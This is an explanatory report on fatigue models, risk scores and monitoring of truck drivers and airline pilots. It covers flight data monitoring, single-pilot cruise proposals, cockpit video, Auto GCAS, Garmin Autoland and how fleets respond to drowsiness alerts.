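Fatigue rises by 0.38 between 22:00 and 05:00, and about two-thirds of that comes from the body clock. A rule that limits only driving hours would treat this shift the same as an eight-hour day shift. The nap reduces fatigue a lot at the start of the shift but less by dawn, because it doesn't change the body clock.

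The basic model underestimates the effect of repeated short nights. If the same driver starts sleeping only five hours a night, from 02:00 to 07:00, sleep pressure on waking is 0.21 after the first short night and 0.22 after the second, then barely changes. But in a 2003 laboratory experiment, Van Dongen and colleagues found that attention kept declining over two weeks in people limited to six hours in bed or less a night. Later models therefore add a component that changes over days, so that one long sleep does not fully make up for a week of short nights.

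A model also needs the person's sleep times. A wrist monitor can estimate these, but many employers have only the work schedule, so the software has to estimate sleep from that. The model in *Nurse rostering with fatigue modelling*, for example, assumes the person does not sleep while working or commuting, then calculates when they would fall asleep and wake up. A driver with a new baby may sleep much less than such a model assumes.

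Commercial products report their results on different scales. *High risk, low rest* reports that a typical office week scores about 41 on FAID Quantum's fatigue scale, and that anything above 80 counts as risky. SAFTE-FAST, another widely used model, scores "effectiveness" instead, so higher numbers are better. A manager who switches products could easily assume that the new scale runs in the same direction as the old one.

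### How well fatigue models predict accidents

Rail accidents provide the most direct test. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006), in *Validation and calibration of a fatigue assessment tool for railroad work schedules*, examined train crews' work histories for the 30 days before 400 accidents caused by human error and 1,000 accidents with other causes. A fatigue score should be related to human error but not to broken rails. If it predicted both equally well, it would probably be picking up something else, such as busy periods on the network. The Los Angeles Times' *Fatigue study may help put train hazards to rest* reported that the model could reliably predict when freight crews were at higher risk of an accident because of fatigue.

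The Federal Railroad Administration then set out a procedure for testing other models. Its *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models* applied this to an earlier FAID product, using data on 732 human-factor accidents and 1,944 others. According to *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2017), the method involves showing a statistically significant relationship between the new model and one that has already passed. This is weaker evidence than a link with accidents, because two models built on the same assumptions can agree and both be wrong.

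For trucks, the main evidence concerns hard braking. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting performance and safety based on driver fatigue*, used data from a field study of 106 American truck drivers. They had the drivers' duty logs, sleep records from wrist monitors, and continuous vehicle data. A fatigue model estimated each driver's fatigue, and a statistical model then related the estimates to hard braking while controlling for the time of day. **Each one-point rise in predicted fatigue went with 7.8% more hard braking.**

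If those increases compound, a 12-point rise would mean about two and a half times as much hard braking. But in Mollicone's early analysis of 48 of the drivers, predicted fatigue was above 12 for only 2.8% of driving time, so there is little data on the most tired drivers. Several of the researchers worked for Pulsar Informatics, which was developing a fatigue meter for trucking companies. Mollicone and colleagues call the results a proof of concept.

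Mollicone and colleagues measured hard braking rather than crashes, and the difference could change the conclusion. Knipling cites truck studies in which safety-critical events were rarest just before dawn, when drivers are most likely to fall asleep and crash. These events were also 1.9 times as likely when observers rated drivers as less fatigued. Traffic probably explains part of the conflict with the 7.8% result. Roads are emptier before dawn, so drivers have fewer reasons to brake, and Mollicone and colleagues adjusted for time of day for that reason. The adjustment cannot account for a driver who falls asleep and never brakes. The study therefore supports the claim that tired drivers react later in traffic, but a company cannot use it to work out how many crashes a better schedule would prevent.

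Sherry and Philbrick report that comparisons found little difference between the models, and that none was very good at predicting the effects of restricted sleep, which is typical of railway work. *Sleep, time, and space* (Maki, Fink and Weaver, 2022) describes a simulated 45-day space mission in which 16 volunteers could sleep five hours on weeknights and eight at weekends. Four models predicted how performance changed over the mission and within each day, but they were less accurate after the five-hour nights. This matters for trucking because the drivers in Mollicone's study slept less than five hours on about 17% of days.

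Predictions are better for groups than for individuals. *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, a study of airline crews in Brazil, warns that fatigue models may miss many people who feel tired. Yet when the researchers averaged the predictions of one such model, SAFTE-FAST, by time of day, the pattern fitted the relative risk of pilot errors. An airline could reasonably use such a model to compare two rosters, while still asking the pilots whether they are fit to fly.

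### Ten crashes among 100 flagged drivers

The gap between predicting accidents for groups and for individuals is just as large with risk scores. Suppose a company has 1,000 drivers, and 30 of them have one crash each per year. The company buys a risk score, and the tenth of drivers it rates riskiest have a third of the crashes, which would be a good result for any product.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
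|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Crash during the year | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Do not crash | 90 | 880 | 970 |
| Share who crash | 10% | 2.2% | 3% |

Flagged drivers are 4.5 times as likely to crash as unflagged drivers, a figure a vendor would no doubt advertise. But 90 of the 100 flagged drivers do not crash, and two-thirds of the crashes involve drivers the score did not flag.

The score is good enough for deciding whom to train first. If training prevented a fifth of crashes among drivers who took it, training the 100 flagged drivers would prevent two crashes a year, while training 100 drivers at random would prevent 0.6. The 90 flagged drivers who would not have crashed would lose a day to a course that may still help them. The same reasoning supports offering a rest day, a medical check for sleep apnoea or a better schedule, since a wrong prediction would do the driver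 little harm as long as the company does not cut the driver's pay.

If the company instead fired all 100 flagged drivers and hired replacements with an average crash rate, the replacements would have three crashes. The company would avoid seven crashes, but 90 people who were not going to crash that year would lose their jobs. The other ten may not deserve dismissal either. In the national study that Knipling cites, the truck driver was not mainly at fault in 44% of truck involvements in serious crashes. The share is probably lower among high-scoring drivers, but it is unlikely to be zero. A company may still have good reason to dismiss someone for a confirmed act, such as repeatedly texting at the wheel. That decision rests on evidence the driver can dispute, whereas nobody can disprove a forecast about next year.

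A very high score doesn't show that a driver is likely to crash unless someone has tested how well scores that high predict crashes. *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* cites a study in which the sleepiest 5% of drivers were twice as likely to have had a recent crash. In this company, doubling the average risk would raise it from 3% to 6% a year, so 94 in 100 of those drivers would not crash that year.

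A buyer can easily test a vendor's score. The company records every driver's score on 1 January, takes no action on the scores, and counts the crashes in each tenth of the ranking at the end of the year. If there were 30 crashes, a worthless score would put about three in the riskiest tenth, and would put ten or more there only about once in 2,000 tries. The company should also rank drivers by miles driven alone, since people who drive more have more chances to crash. If that ranking predicts crashes as well as the score does, the score adds nothing. A company with 100 drivers would have about three crashes a year, too few to learn anything from. It would need to pool its records with other companies or ask the vendor for results from customers whose data wasn't used to build the score.

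### Average sleepers, hard routes and changing data

Critics object that fatigue models assume an average sleeper, whom no real person matches exactly. In the night-shift example, fatigue peaks at about 06:00 and then starts to fall as the body clock recovers. For someone whose clock runs three hours later, the same equations predict a peak at about 09:00, after the shift ends and possibly during the drive home. People also differ in how much sleep they need and how badly a short night affects them.

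Defenders reply that models can allow for some of this. *Nurse rostering with fatigue modelling* runs its model with several biological profiles, and employers can replace guessed sleep times with recorded ones. Recorded times improve the estimate, but they also let the employer know when its workers sleep. A simpler defence is that a schedule that is bad for the average person is bad for most people, so the model can help design rosters even if it is wrong about a particular driver. The objection is therefore strong when a model is used to declare someone fit to drive, but fairly weak when it is used to eliminate the worst shifts.

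Another complaint about risk scores is that they blame drivers for their routes. *Which Fleet Types Have the Highest Severe Speeding Rates?* (Howell, 2026) cites research by the data company SambaSafety that found significant differences in speeding between industries. SambaSafety's *2025 Driver Risk Report* (2025) also found a 15-point gap in violation rates between the highest and lowest regions of the United States and Canada, and noted that differences in enforcement can affect these rates. A driver may therefore have more violations because the local police write more tickets. The time of day matters too. FleetOwner's *Netradyne identifies midday peak in severe driving alerts to improve fleet safety* (2026) reported that distraction and close following made up more than 70% of severe alerts in the busiest ten minutes of the day. City drivers who work at midday have more traffic around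 them, and so more chances to follow another vehicle too closely. Night drivers may get more drowsiness alerts because of the shifts their managers assigned.

The usual remedy is to compare drivers with others who do the same work. Suppose a city driver brakes hard 12 times per 1,000 miles and a motorway driver six times. If the averages are 15 for city routes and three for motorways, the motorway driver is the one who may need coaching. Insurers could fairly object that this adjustment hides real danger, since a risky route is still risky with a careful driver, so it makes sense to keep both figures. A company can use the unadjusted figure to decide which routes and shifts to change, and the adjusted one to choose whom to coach.

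The hardest problem is that acting on a score changes the data used to judge it. Suppose the company trains its 100 flagged drivers and their crashes fall from ten to five. Their crash rate is now 5%, only a little over twice the rate of the other drivers, so the score looks half as good as before. If the vendor refits the model to the new data, the weights on the warning signs will shrink, and next year's score may miss similar drivers who have had no training. A score can also look more accurate than it is. Managers who watch flagged drivers more closely will find more violations, which raise those drivers' scores and seem to confirm the original prediction.

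The company can judge the score on the year before anyone acted on it, and keep a record of who received training and when. This works for a while, but the old test becomes less relevant as routes, vehicles and drivers change. A company that can train only 50 of its 100 flagged drivers at a time could draw lots to decide who goes first and use those still waiting as controls, as in the staggered trial described earlier. However, 50 drivers would have only two or three crashes in six months, so several companies would have to combine their results.

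## Monitoring pilots

Airlines can test a roster with a fatigue model before anyone flies it, and afterwards they can study how each crew handled the aircraft. They rarely point a camera at a pilot's face, partly because airliners already carry recorders that store hundreds of measurements. An airline can use these to examine every flight without adding a sensor to the cockpit.

Airline pilots also have a colleague watching them. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (2024), a study by Rutten, Roelen and colleagues for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that pilots train to watch each other for incapacitation, meaning any loss of fitness likely to endanger the flight. If one pilot fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, the other should strongly suspect that something is wrong. A truck driver alone at night has no colleague to notice a problem, so a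 trucking company has more to gain from a camera than an airline does.

### How flight data monitoring works

Flight data monitoring starts with a recorder that stores altitude, airspeed, pitch, bank, engine power, flap position and control movements, many of them at least once a second. The airline copies the data after landing, often over a wireless link.

Software then compares each flight with a set of thresholds. One rule might flag an approach if the aircraft is more than 15 knots above its target speed at 500 feet, and rate the event as serious above 25 knots. After a fast approach, the aircraft needs more runway to stop. An analyst checks the flagged events and discards those caused by a faulty sensor.

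The next stage, trend analysis, looks for patterns across many flights. Suppose an airline makes 20,000 landings in three months and the software flags 400 fast approaches, or 2%. At one airport, it flags 90 out of 900, or 10%. The likely cause is something about that airport, such as controllers who keep arriving aircraft high for too long. The airline can brief its crews and ask the controllers to change the procedure without knowing who was flying.

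Sometimes the data show what happened but not why. Analysts normally work without names, so they ask a trusted intermediary to find out why. This person, called a gatekeeper in the United States, is often a pilot chosen with the union's agreement. Only the intermediary can identify the crew. He or she contacts them privately and passes on their explanation without their names. In the Australian truck fleet described earlier, by contrast, dispatchers soon learned which truck had a drowsy driver.

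The method has a blind spot. If a pilot dozes off in cruise while the autopilot flies, the recorded flight can look perfect.

### Protection from punishment

European rules require airlines to monitor flight data on aeroplanes above 27 tonnes and to do so without punishing the crew. In the United States the programmes are voluntary. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), promises not to use data from an approved programme to take action against an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The EU's 2014 law on reporting safety incidents has similar exceptions for wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk. These promises bind regulators and employers, but a court may still demand the data after a crash.

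Offering pilots confidentiality can help an airline get their honest accounts of what led to a bad landing. It does not need to offer confidentiality to get the flight data, because the recorder captures the landing whether or not the pilot cooperates. Fear of punishment could also make pilots fly less safely. A pilot who expects trouble over a firm touchdown may float along the runway to land softly and use up the distance needed to stop.

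Anonymity may keep a dangerous pilot in the cockpit. If the same captain flew ten of the 90 fast approaches, the analysts might see ten unconnected events. Airlines can reduce this risk by giving each pilot a code, so that the intermediary can notice repetition and arrange extra training. Some agreements also allow the airline to learn the pilot's name if the pilot refuses the training. This is a reasonable compromise, but it relies heavily on the judgement of one intermediary, who may know the pilot well. Anonymity is also weak at a small airline, where anyone with the roster can work out who was flying.

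### Managing fatigue through the roster

Limits on working hours are the oldest protection against tired pilots. Since 2014, American rules for passenger airlines have capped a two-pilot crew's duty period at 9 to 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. The crew must have ten hours off beforehand, including a chance to sleep for eight.

These limits guarantee crews time to sleep, but crews may still sleep too little. Many airlines so add fatigue risk management, in which they collect evidence on how tired their crews are and adjust the rosters. They use a fatigue model to compare draft rosters, invite crews to report fatigue confidentially, and run sleep studies on difficult routes. Regulators may let an airline depart from the standard limits if this evidence shows that its crews will be at least as alert as they would be under those limits.

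In a typical sleep study, pilots wear wrist monitors, keep sleep diaries and take short reaction-time tests. One study reviewed by Maki and colleagues followed 44 short-haul pilots in the United States. The pilots slept 5.7 hours before early starts and 6.8 hours before later flights. A second paper on what appear to be the same pilots gives 7.4 and 8.2 hours, so the loss of about an hour is more certain than the total hours of sleep.

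The pilots' reactions were slower on early, midday and late duties than on mid-morning ones. They also overestimated how long they had slept, which is a problem for any airline that relies on pilots to declare themselves rested.

Long-haul crews can sleep on board while relief pilots fly. Researchers who combined four studies of 237 pilots found that the pilots slept a median of 3.7 hours in flight and a median total of 4.8 hours in the 24 hours before descent began. At that point, their median rating on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale was still 3 (fairly alert), but individual ratings went as high as 9 (fighting sleep).

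Pilots report a lot of fatigue. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues surveyed European pilots in late 2023 and analysed 6,300 responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment they had seen or experienced, 39% mentioned fatigue, more than any other type. Many had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so, and 3,369 said they had noticed a colleague with closed eyes. Many also blamed exhausting rosters or said duty limits gave too little protection.

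The survey can't show how often pilots fall asleep, because the researchers counted each type of event only once per person and pilots worried about fatigue may have been more likely to respond. But it suggests that legal rosters still produce tired crews.

### Live monitoring of pilots

The live monitors already in service mostly check whether the pilot is doing anything. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks the use of certain switches, including those on the autopilot panel and the radio. If nobody touches them for a set time, the message "PILOT RESPONSE" appears. The system gives no alerts below 20,000 feet or during a climb, when crews are normally busy. It needs no camera or medical data, which makes it easier for pilots to accept.

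Inactivity is a crude measure, because an alert pilot may have little to do for long stretches of a cruise. In the early 2000s, researchers tested a similar monitor for Airbus with 28 pilots on 28 flights. They found that control inputs alone did not reliably reveal fatigue and that the system might also need to measure eye movements. Railways have had the opposite problem with the dead man's switch, which brakes the train unless the driver operates it regularly or keeps it pressed. In the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia, the foot pedal stayed down after the driver was incapacitated, so the switch did not brake the train.

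Eye tracking and other sensors for detecting incapacitation remain largely experimental in airliners. In 2020 and 2021, a European project called HIPNOSIS developed a dashboard camera and other sensors to detect pilot drowsiness, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A newer project, RESPONSE, led by the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, combines incapacitation monitoring with a safe return to land. CORDIS lists its target as technology readiness level 2 on a nine-level scale, which means the project aims to formulate a concept, not build a working product.

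Simons, Maher and colleagues judged in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (July 2025) that sensors and algorithms for detecting incapacitation were either unavailable or not reliable enough. Simons also worked on the EASA study, so this is not independent confirmation of it.

Sunglasses and changing light interfere with cockpit cameras, as they do with truck cameras. A fixed camera also can't see a pilot's eyes when the pilot turns away, so a cockpit may need several cameras. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues add that European data-protection and medical-confidentiality laws may prevent airlines from monitoring pilots' vital signs at all.

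The base-rate problem is also far worse than with drowsy drivers, because incapacitation is rarer. For pilots aged 55 to 64, the researchers' upper estimate of sudden, complete incapacitation is about one case per million hours. A detector that caught every case and gave one false alarm per 1,000 hours would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but delay the warning. The researchers give the example of a pilot who might have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before the algorithm could report it reliably.

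Whether 1,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. If each alarm only woke a second pilot, and rest periods lasted two to two and a half hours, false alarms would interrupt about one in every 400 to 500 rest periods. That might be tolerable, but automatically diverting to the nearest airport at the same rate would not be.

### One pilot at the controls

This question became urgent when aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum crew operations. Long flights could then carry fewer pilots, but nobody would sit beside the one at the controls. Flying the whole trip with a single pilot is a separate, more ambitious proposal.

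EASA commissioned researchers in the Netherlands and Germany to find out whether the cruise proposal could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equal safety cannot currently be demonstrated. Their main concerns are detecting incapacitation, losing a second person to check decisions, and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

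The researchers take a human co-pilot as the standard that a monitor for incapacitation must match. A 1971 study simulated subtle incapacitation and found that colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice it, averaging 90 seconds. Existing sensors are slower and less accurate, partly because a co-pilot can notice sweating, pale skin or illogical actions and then ask a question. The 90-second benchmark is weak because it comes from one study more than 50 years old, but the researchers' broader argument doesn't depend on it, since they found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation.

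The proposal may also make fatigue more likely. In simulator trials, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and those flying alone reported boredom throughout. An airline could have a cabin crew member check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but the pilot might fall asleep just after a check, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

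Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator trials found no measurable effect on performance, though they included few participants. Many pilots also found it hard to follow the rule that a newly woken colleague should wait before helping, especially if the sleeper was the captain. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

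The trials also included an example of a second pilot helping to correct a mistake. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and the two pilots reviewed it together.

The study does not prove that flying with one pilot during cruise will always be less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned monitors and other equipment, so the researchers could not judge whether these would work. The burden of proof is still on the manufacturers, because they want to remove an existing safeguard.

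AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before going further with single-pilot operations. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, cockpits would need systems to monitor the pilot's health, manage workload and detect security threats before EASA reconsidered its rules. The agency also said that flying airliners with a single pilot throughout the flight was "not foreseeable in the next decade", as AFM reported in *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. Airbus responded that pilots would remain central to operations.

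IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, and the EASA study does not support the conclusion that automation never will. The study does support the federation's view that no adequate substitute exists yet.

### Video recorders in the cockpit

Accident investigators also want cockpit cameras, but they would use the footage after a crash to see what the crew had done. Airliners already record voices and flight data, but neither reliably shows who moved a switch or what a pilot was looking at.

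The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has long called for image recorders. Its page *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* argues that video would have been extremely helpful after crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. It also reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not required the recorders, citing privacy, security, cost and other concerns. The Independent's *Air India crash reignites decades-old debate* reported that cockpit footage helped Australian investigators establish that the pilot was distracted before a 2023 helicopter crash.

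American pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), object that cameras would invade privacy and that airlines could use the footage for discipline. In a statement quoted by the travel blog One Mile at a Time, ALPA also complained that the law requires the NTSB to keep voice recordings private but does not prevent airlines or others from disclosing them. The blog's author doubted that an airline would want to publish them.

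Technical limits could answer part of the objection. Standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, allow for a camera view that excludes the head and shoulders of seated pilots. This view would still show their hands and the instruments. An airline could also encrypt the footage so that only accident investigators could open it.

Pilots have some reason to doubt that such limits would last. Airlines first carried flight data recorders to explain crashes and later used the data for routine monitoring. The same could happen with video. Truck drivers have similar worries about cameras in their cabs, but they usually have less union protection.

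The dispute returned to the news after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. As The Air Current reported, the preliminary investigation found that the engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position shortly after take-off. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so.

Reuters' *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders* (2025) reported that Willie Walsh, a former pilot who headed the airlines' trade association IATA, supported using video. In a longer version of the story on StratNews Global, Walsh said video could help investigators with the question of mental health. He was probably expecting too much, because footage could show whether a pilot moved the switches but might not show why.

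The role of those switches is still disputed after more than a year of investigation. In July 2026, the Indian government said that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the switches' locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The Federation of Indian Pilots disputes the suggestion of pilot error. Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* reports that the federation's simulator tests suggest the switches stayed in the run position during the first seconds of the flight and that a system or electrical failure may be to blame.

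Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the investigation was nearly complete. The government asked India's Supreme Court for another two to three weeks, according to Mehta, in *Air India AI 171 Crash*. Most airliners still have no cockpit video, even after the crash. Video of the switches might have shown investigators within days who, if anyone, touched them.

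### Systems that take control

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 and F-35 fighters can already act when a pilot does not. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or fly into the ground while concentrating on a target.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, without trying to measure the pilot's condition. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override the recovery with the controls and resumes flying the aircraft afterwards.

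Auto GCAS's designers ranked their priorities in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last even though it is the system's purpose. They reasoned that a recovery at the wrong moment could be dangerous, and that pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already.

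The US Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots since it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive. This evidence is more direct than most evidence for driver monitoring, because flight data can show that a particular aircraft was heading for the ground and that its pilot was not responding. Investigators do not have to infer a benefit from crash rates.

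Emergency automatic landing is the civilian counterpart. Garmin's Autoland, available on some smaller aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages and lands. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or, on some aircraft, if the cabin loses pressure. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

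Garmin Autoland's first confirmed emergency use came on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. King Air Magazine reported that a workshop had installed Autoland in the 1984 aircraft that February. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and the system activated automatically, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

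Both pilots were conscious, contrary to early accounts such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, which reported that the pilot had become incapacitated. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on, as heise online reported in *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The operator praised their judgement in a statement quoted by Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

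The landing therefore shows that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot. Acting on the loss of pressure was still sensible, because the pilots could have passed out within minutes and were free to take over if the system made a mistake.

Both systems rely on narrow triggers. Distance to the ground and cabin pressure are much easier to measure than alertness, and neither measurement depends on the shape of a pilot's eyes. False activations should therefore be rarer, which is very important when the system's response is to take over the aircraft. But even a simple trigger can fail. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly before the crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

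Systems with narrow triggers also miss many problems. Auto GCAS does nothing about a confused pilot who stays clear of the ground, and Autoland may not react to one who keeps pressing buttons. A system that any pilot can override would not stop someone who intends to crash, as the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner did in 2015. A system without an override might have saved those passengers, but it would leave every other crew unable to correct it if it failed.

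## Acting on alerts and checking the monitor

Trucking companies that adopted monitoring systems early had to work out for themselves how to respond to alerts. Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer (2019), in *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, interviewed 79 people at 12 Australian operators and found no agreement. Some companies told drivers to stop at the next safe place after one alert, others only after three. None let a driver continue after a third alert without an extended sleep, which ranged from a "power nap" to seven hours. For earlier alerts, most companies used breaks of 15 to 30 minutes, but none could cite evidence for that length.

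### Who hears about an alert, and who can order a stop

Australia's truck-safety regulator, the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR), has since published voluntary templates adapted from companies that use the technology. Under the NHVR's *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology (FDDT) Good practice guidance material* (2024), a supervisor phones the driver after a fatigue alert and assesses the risk. The response becomes stricter with each alert.

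| Fatigue alerts | Response in NHVR's templates |
|---|---|
| First in a shift | Depending on the risk: keep monitoring, a 15-minute break, a 30-minute break with a chance to nap, or stop for at least seven hours |
| Second in a shift | A 30-minute break with a chance to nap, or stop for at least seven hours |
| Third in a shift | Stop for at least seven hours |
| Three in seven days, over two or more shifts | A recovery break that includes a night's sleep, and an investigation of the cause |

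The templates call for contact "as soon as possible", but a company needs a time limit it can check. A truck at 90 km/h covers 1.5 km every minute. If a reviewer checks the clip within two minutes of the alarm and a dispatcher phones within five, the truck will have gone up to 7.5 km by the time of the call. If the driver does not answer, NHVR recommends trying again and checking the tracking data to see whether the truck is still moving. Distraction alerts can usually wait until the next scheduled stop, because a phone call would distract the driver again.

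Drivers need the authority to stop without asking anyone, since the company may hear of an alert late or not at all. All 12 companies that Higginson and colleagues visited gave drivers this right. The dispatcher on duty should also be able to order a stop, and so should an outside responder who cannot reach the dispatcher. Nobody should be able to use the lack of an alert as a reason to order a tired driver to continue, because a detector can miss many drowsy drivers.

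Companies should test the templates before relying on them. One of NHVR's forms adds up four answers, each scored from 1 to 10: alertness now, alertness at the time of the alert, hours of sleep and quality of sleep. Only drivers with the maximum score of 40 count as low risk. Someone who slept well for eight hours and scores 8 on every question gets 32 points, a moderate risk that requires a 15-minute break. Erring towards rest is safer, but supervisors may stop taking the form seriously if they notice that nobody ever passes.

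The form also relies on drivers to judge their own alertness, which tired people do badly. Another NHVR form includes the question of whether the driver heard or felt the alarm, which is harder to get wrong. If the driver did not, the supervisor tells them to pull over and rest.

Companies should also follow up on fatigue alerts after the shift, because the cause often arises before the shift starts. Companies told Higginson and colleagues that most fatigue alerts came in the first few hours of driving, often on early starts. In one example in NHVR's guidance, a driver reported feeling fine when asked about a first alert, but mentioned a teething baby and poor sleep after a second. The company changed the driver's start times.

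This also affects how much a company should expect from alerts. Australia's 2026 Master Code, a voluntary industry benchmark, lists detection technology as a way to control fatigue but calls it reactive rather than predictive. Seeing Machines' *Fatigue, distraction and the NHVR 2026 Master Code of Practice* (2026) replies that the firm's Guardian system continuously estimates sleepiness and warns drivers earlier. Even an earlier warning comes after the driver has set out tired.

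### Pay and delivery times

NHVR's guidance does not cover pay, which may determine whether drivers follow the rest of it. Many American truck drivers earn by the mile. At 60 cents a mile and 60 mph, a half-hour break costs the driver $18 and a seven-hour stop about $250. Drivers who would lose that much have a strong reason to tell the dispatcher they are fine, even if they aren't.

The company can remove that reason by paying for any rest it orders at the driver's usual hourly earnings. Drivers seem unlikely to arrive tired on purpose for $18, and repeated alerts would trigger an investigation anyway. It is better to pay also for breaks that drivers take before the alarm sounds, up to a monthly limit. Paying only for breaks that follow a confirmed alert would limit abuse, but it would penalise drivers who stop early.

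Delivery times need a similar arrangement. NHVR suggests agreeing with customers in advance that some late arrivals are "safety delays". The contract should waive late fees for these and make the dispatcher, not the driver, responsible for telling the customer. Otherwise the dispatcher who has to order a stop will also be under pressure to get the load there.

### Warning, coaching, removal from duty and discipline

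A company can respond in four main ways, and they need different standards of evidence.

| Response | Best suited to | Evidence needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Every alert | The software's reading | The driver carries on |
| Coaching | Repeated distraction or close following | A clip that a person has confirmed | Resentment if the clip is wrong |
| Removal from duty | Drowsiness | A confirmed clip, or the driver's own word | Lost pay and late deliveries |
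| Discipline | Deliberate acts, such as texting | A confirmed clip, the driver's account and a chance to appeal | Drivers hide problems |

Warnings alone are inexpensive, but the trials described earlier show that tired drivers often keep driving after receiving one. There is better evidence that coaching reduces risky habits, though it can do little for a driver whose roster allows only five hours of sleep. Taking a driver off duty deals with the immediate danger, and doing so costs less overall as events become rarer.

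Disciplining drivers is a poor response to drowsiness itself. The NHVR notes that drivers can generally control distraction but not a microsleep, which is a brief involuntary sleep. If drivers expect to be punished for microsleeps, they will hide the poor sleep that the company needs to know about. Airlines use a trusted intermediary for much the same reason.

A driver's actions afterwards are a fairer ground for discipline. Owner Driver's *FWC upholds driver dismissal over microsleep event* reported that Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the mining company BHP's dismissal of a dump-truck driver. He had a microsleep, hit the bank beside the road and drove on for about 2 km before stopping. BHP found that he had failed to report the incident properly and preserve the scene. But if a company punishes late reports harshly, some drivers may stop reporting altogether.

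### How a stream of clips changes the reviewers

Most of these responses depend on a person confirming the clip. An example fleet of 500 trucks drives a combined 5,000 hours a day and uses the illustrative detector described earlier, which catches 90% of real events and gives one false alarm per 100 hours.

| Per day | At first | After drivers improve |
|---|---|---|
| Real events in clips | 252 | 6 |
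| False alarms in clips | 50 | 50 |
| Total clips | 302 | 56 |
| Share of clips that are real | 83% | About 10% |
| Real events with no clip | 28 | Fewer than 1 |

At first, a reviewer who confirmed every clip without looking would be right 83% of the time but would send the company 50 false reports a day. Later, a reviewer could be right 89% of the time by dismissing every clip, but would discard all six real events. A chart of average accuracy would not show that either reviewer was careless. Reviewers therefore learn to confirm clips without checking them in the early months and to dismiss them later, although the software has not changed.

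Experiments support both worries. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so they ignore most alarms from an unreliable system. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the 16% rate, the reviewers in this fleet would dismiss about one real event a day. Spotting a drowsy face in a video is a different task, so the exact figure may not apply.

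Experts can rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions too. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the right answer 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A clip labelled "drowsy" could have a similar effect on a reviewer with a few days' training.

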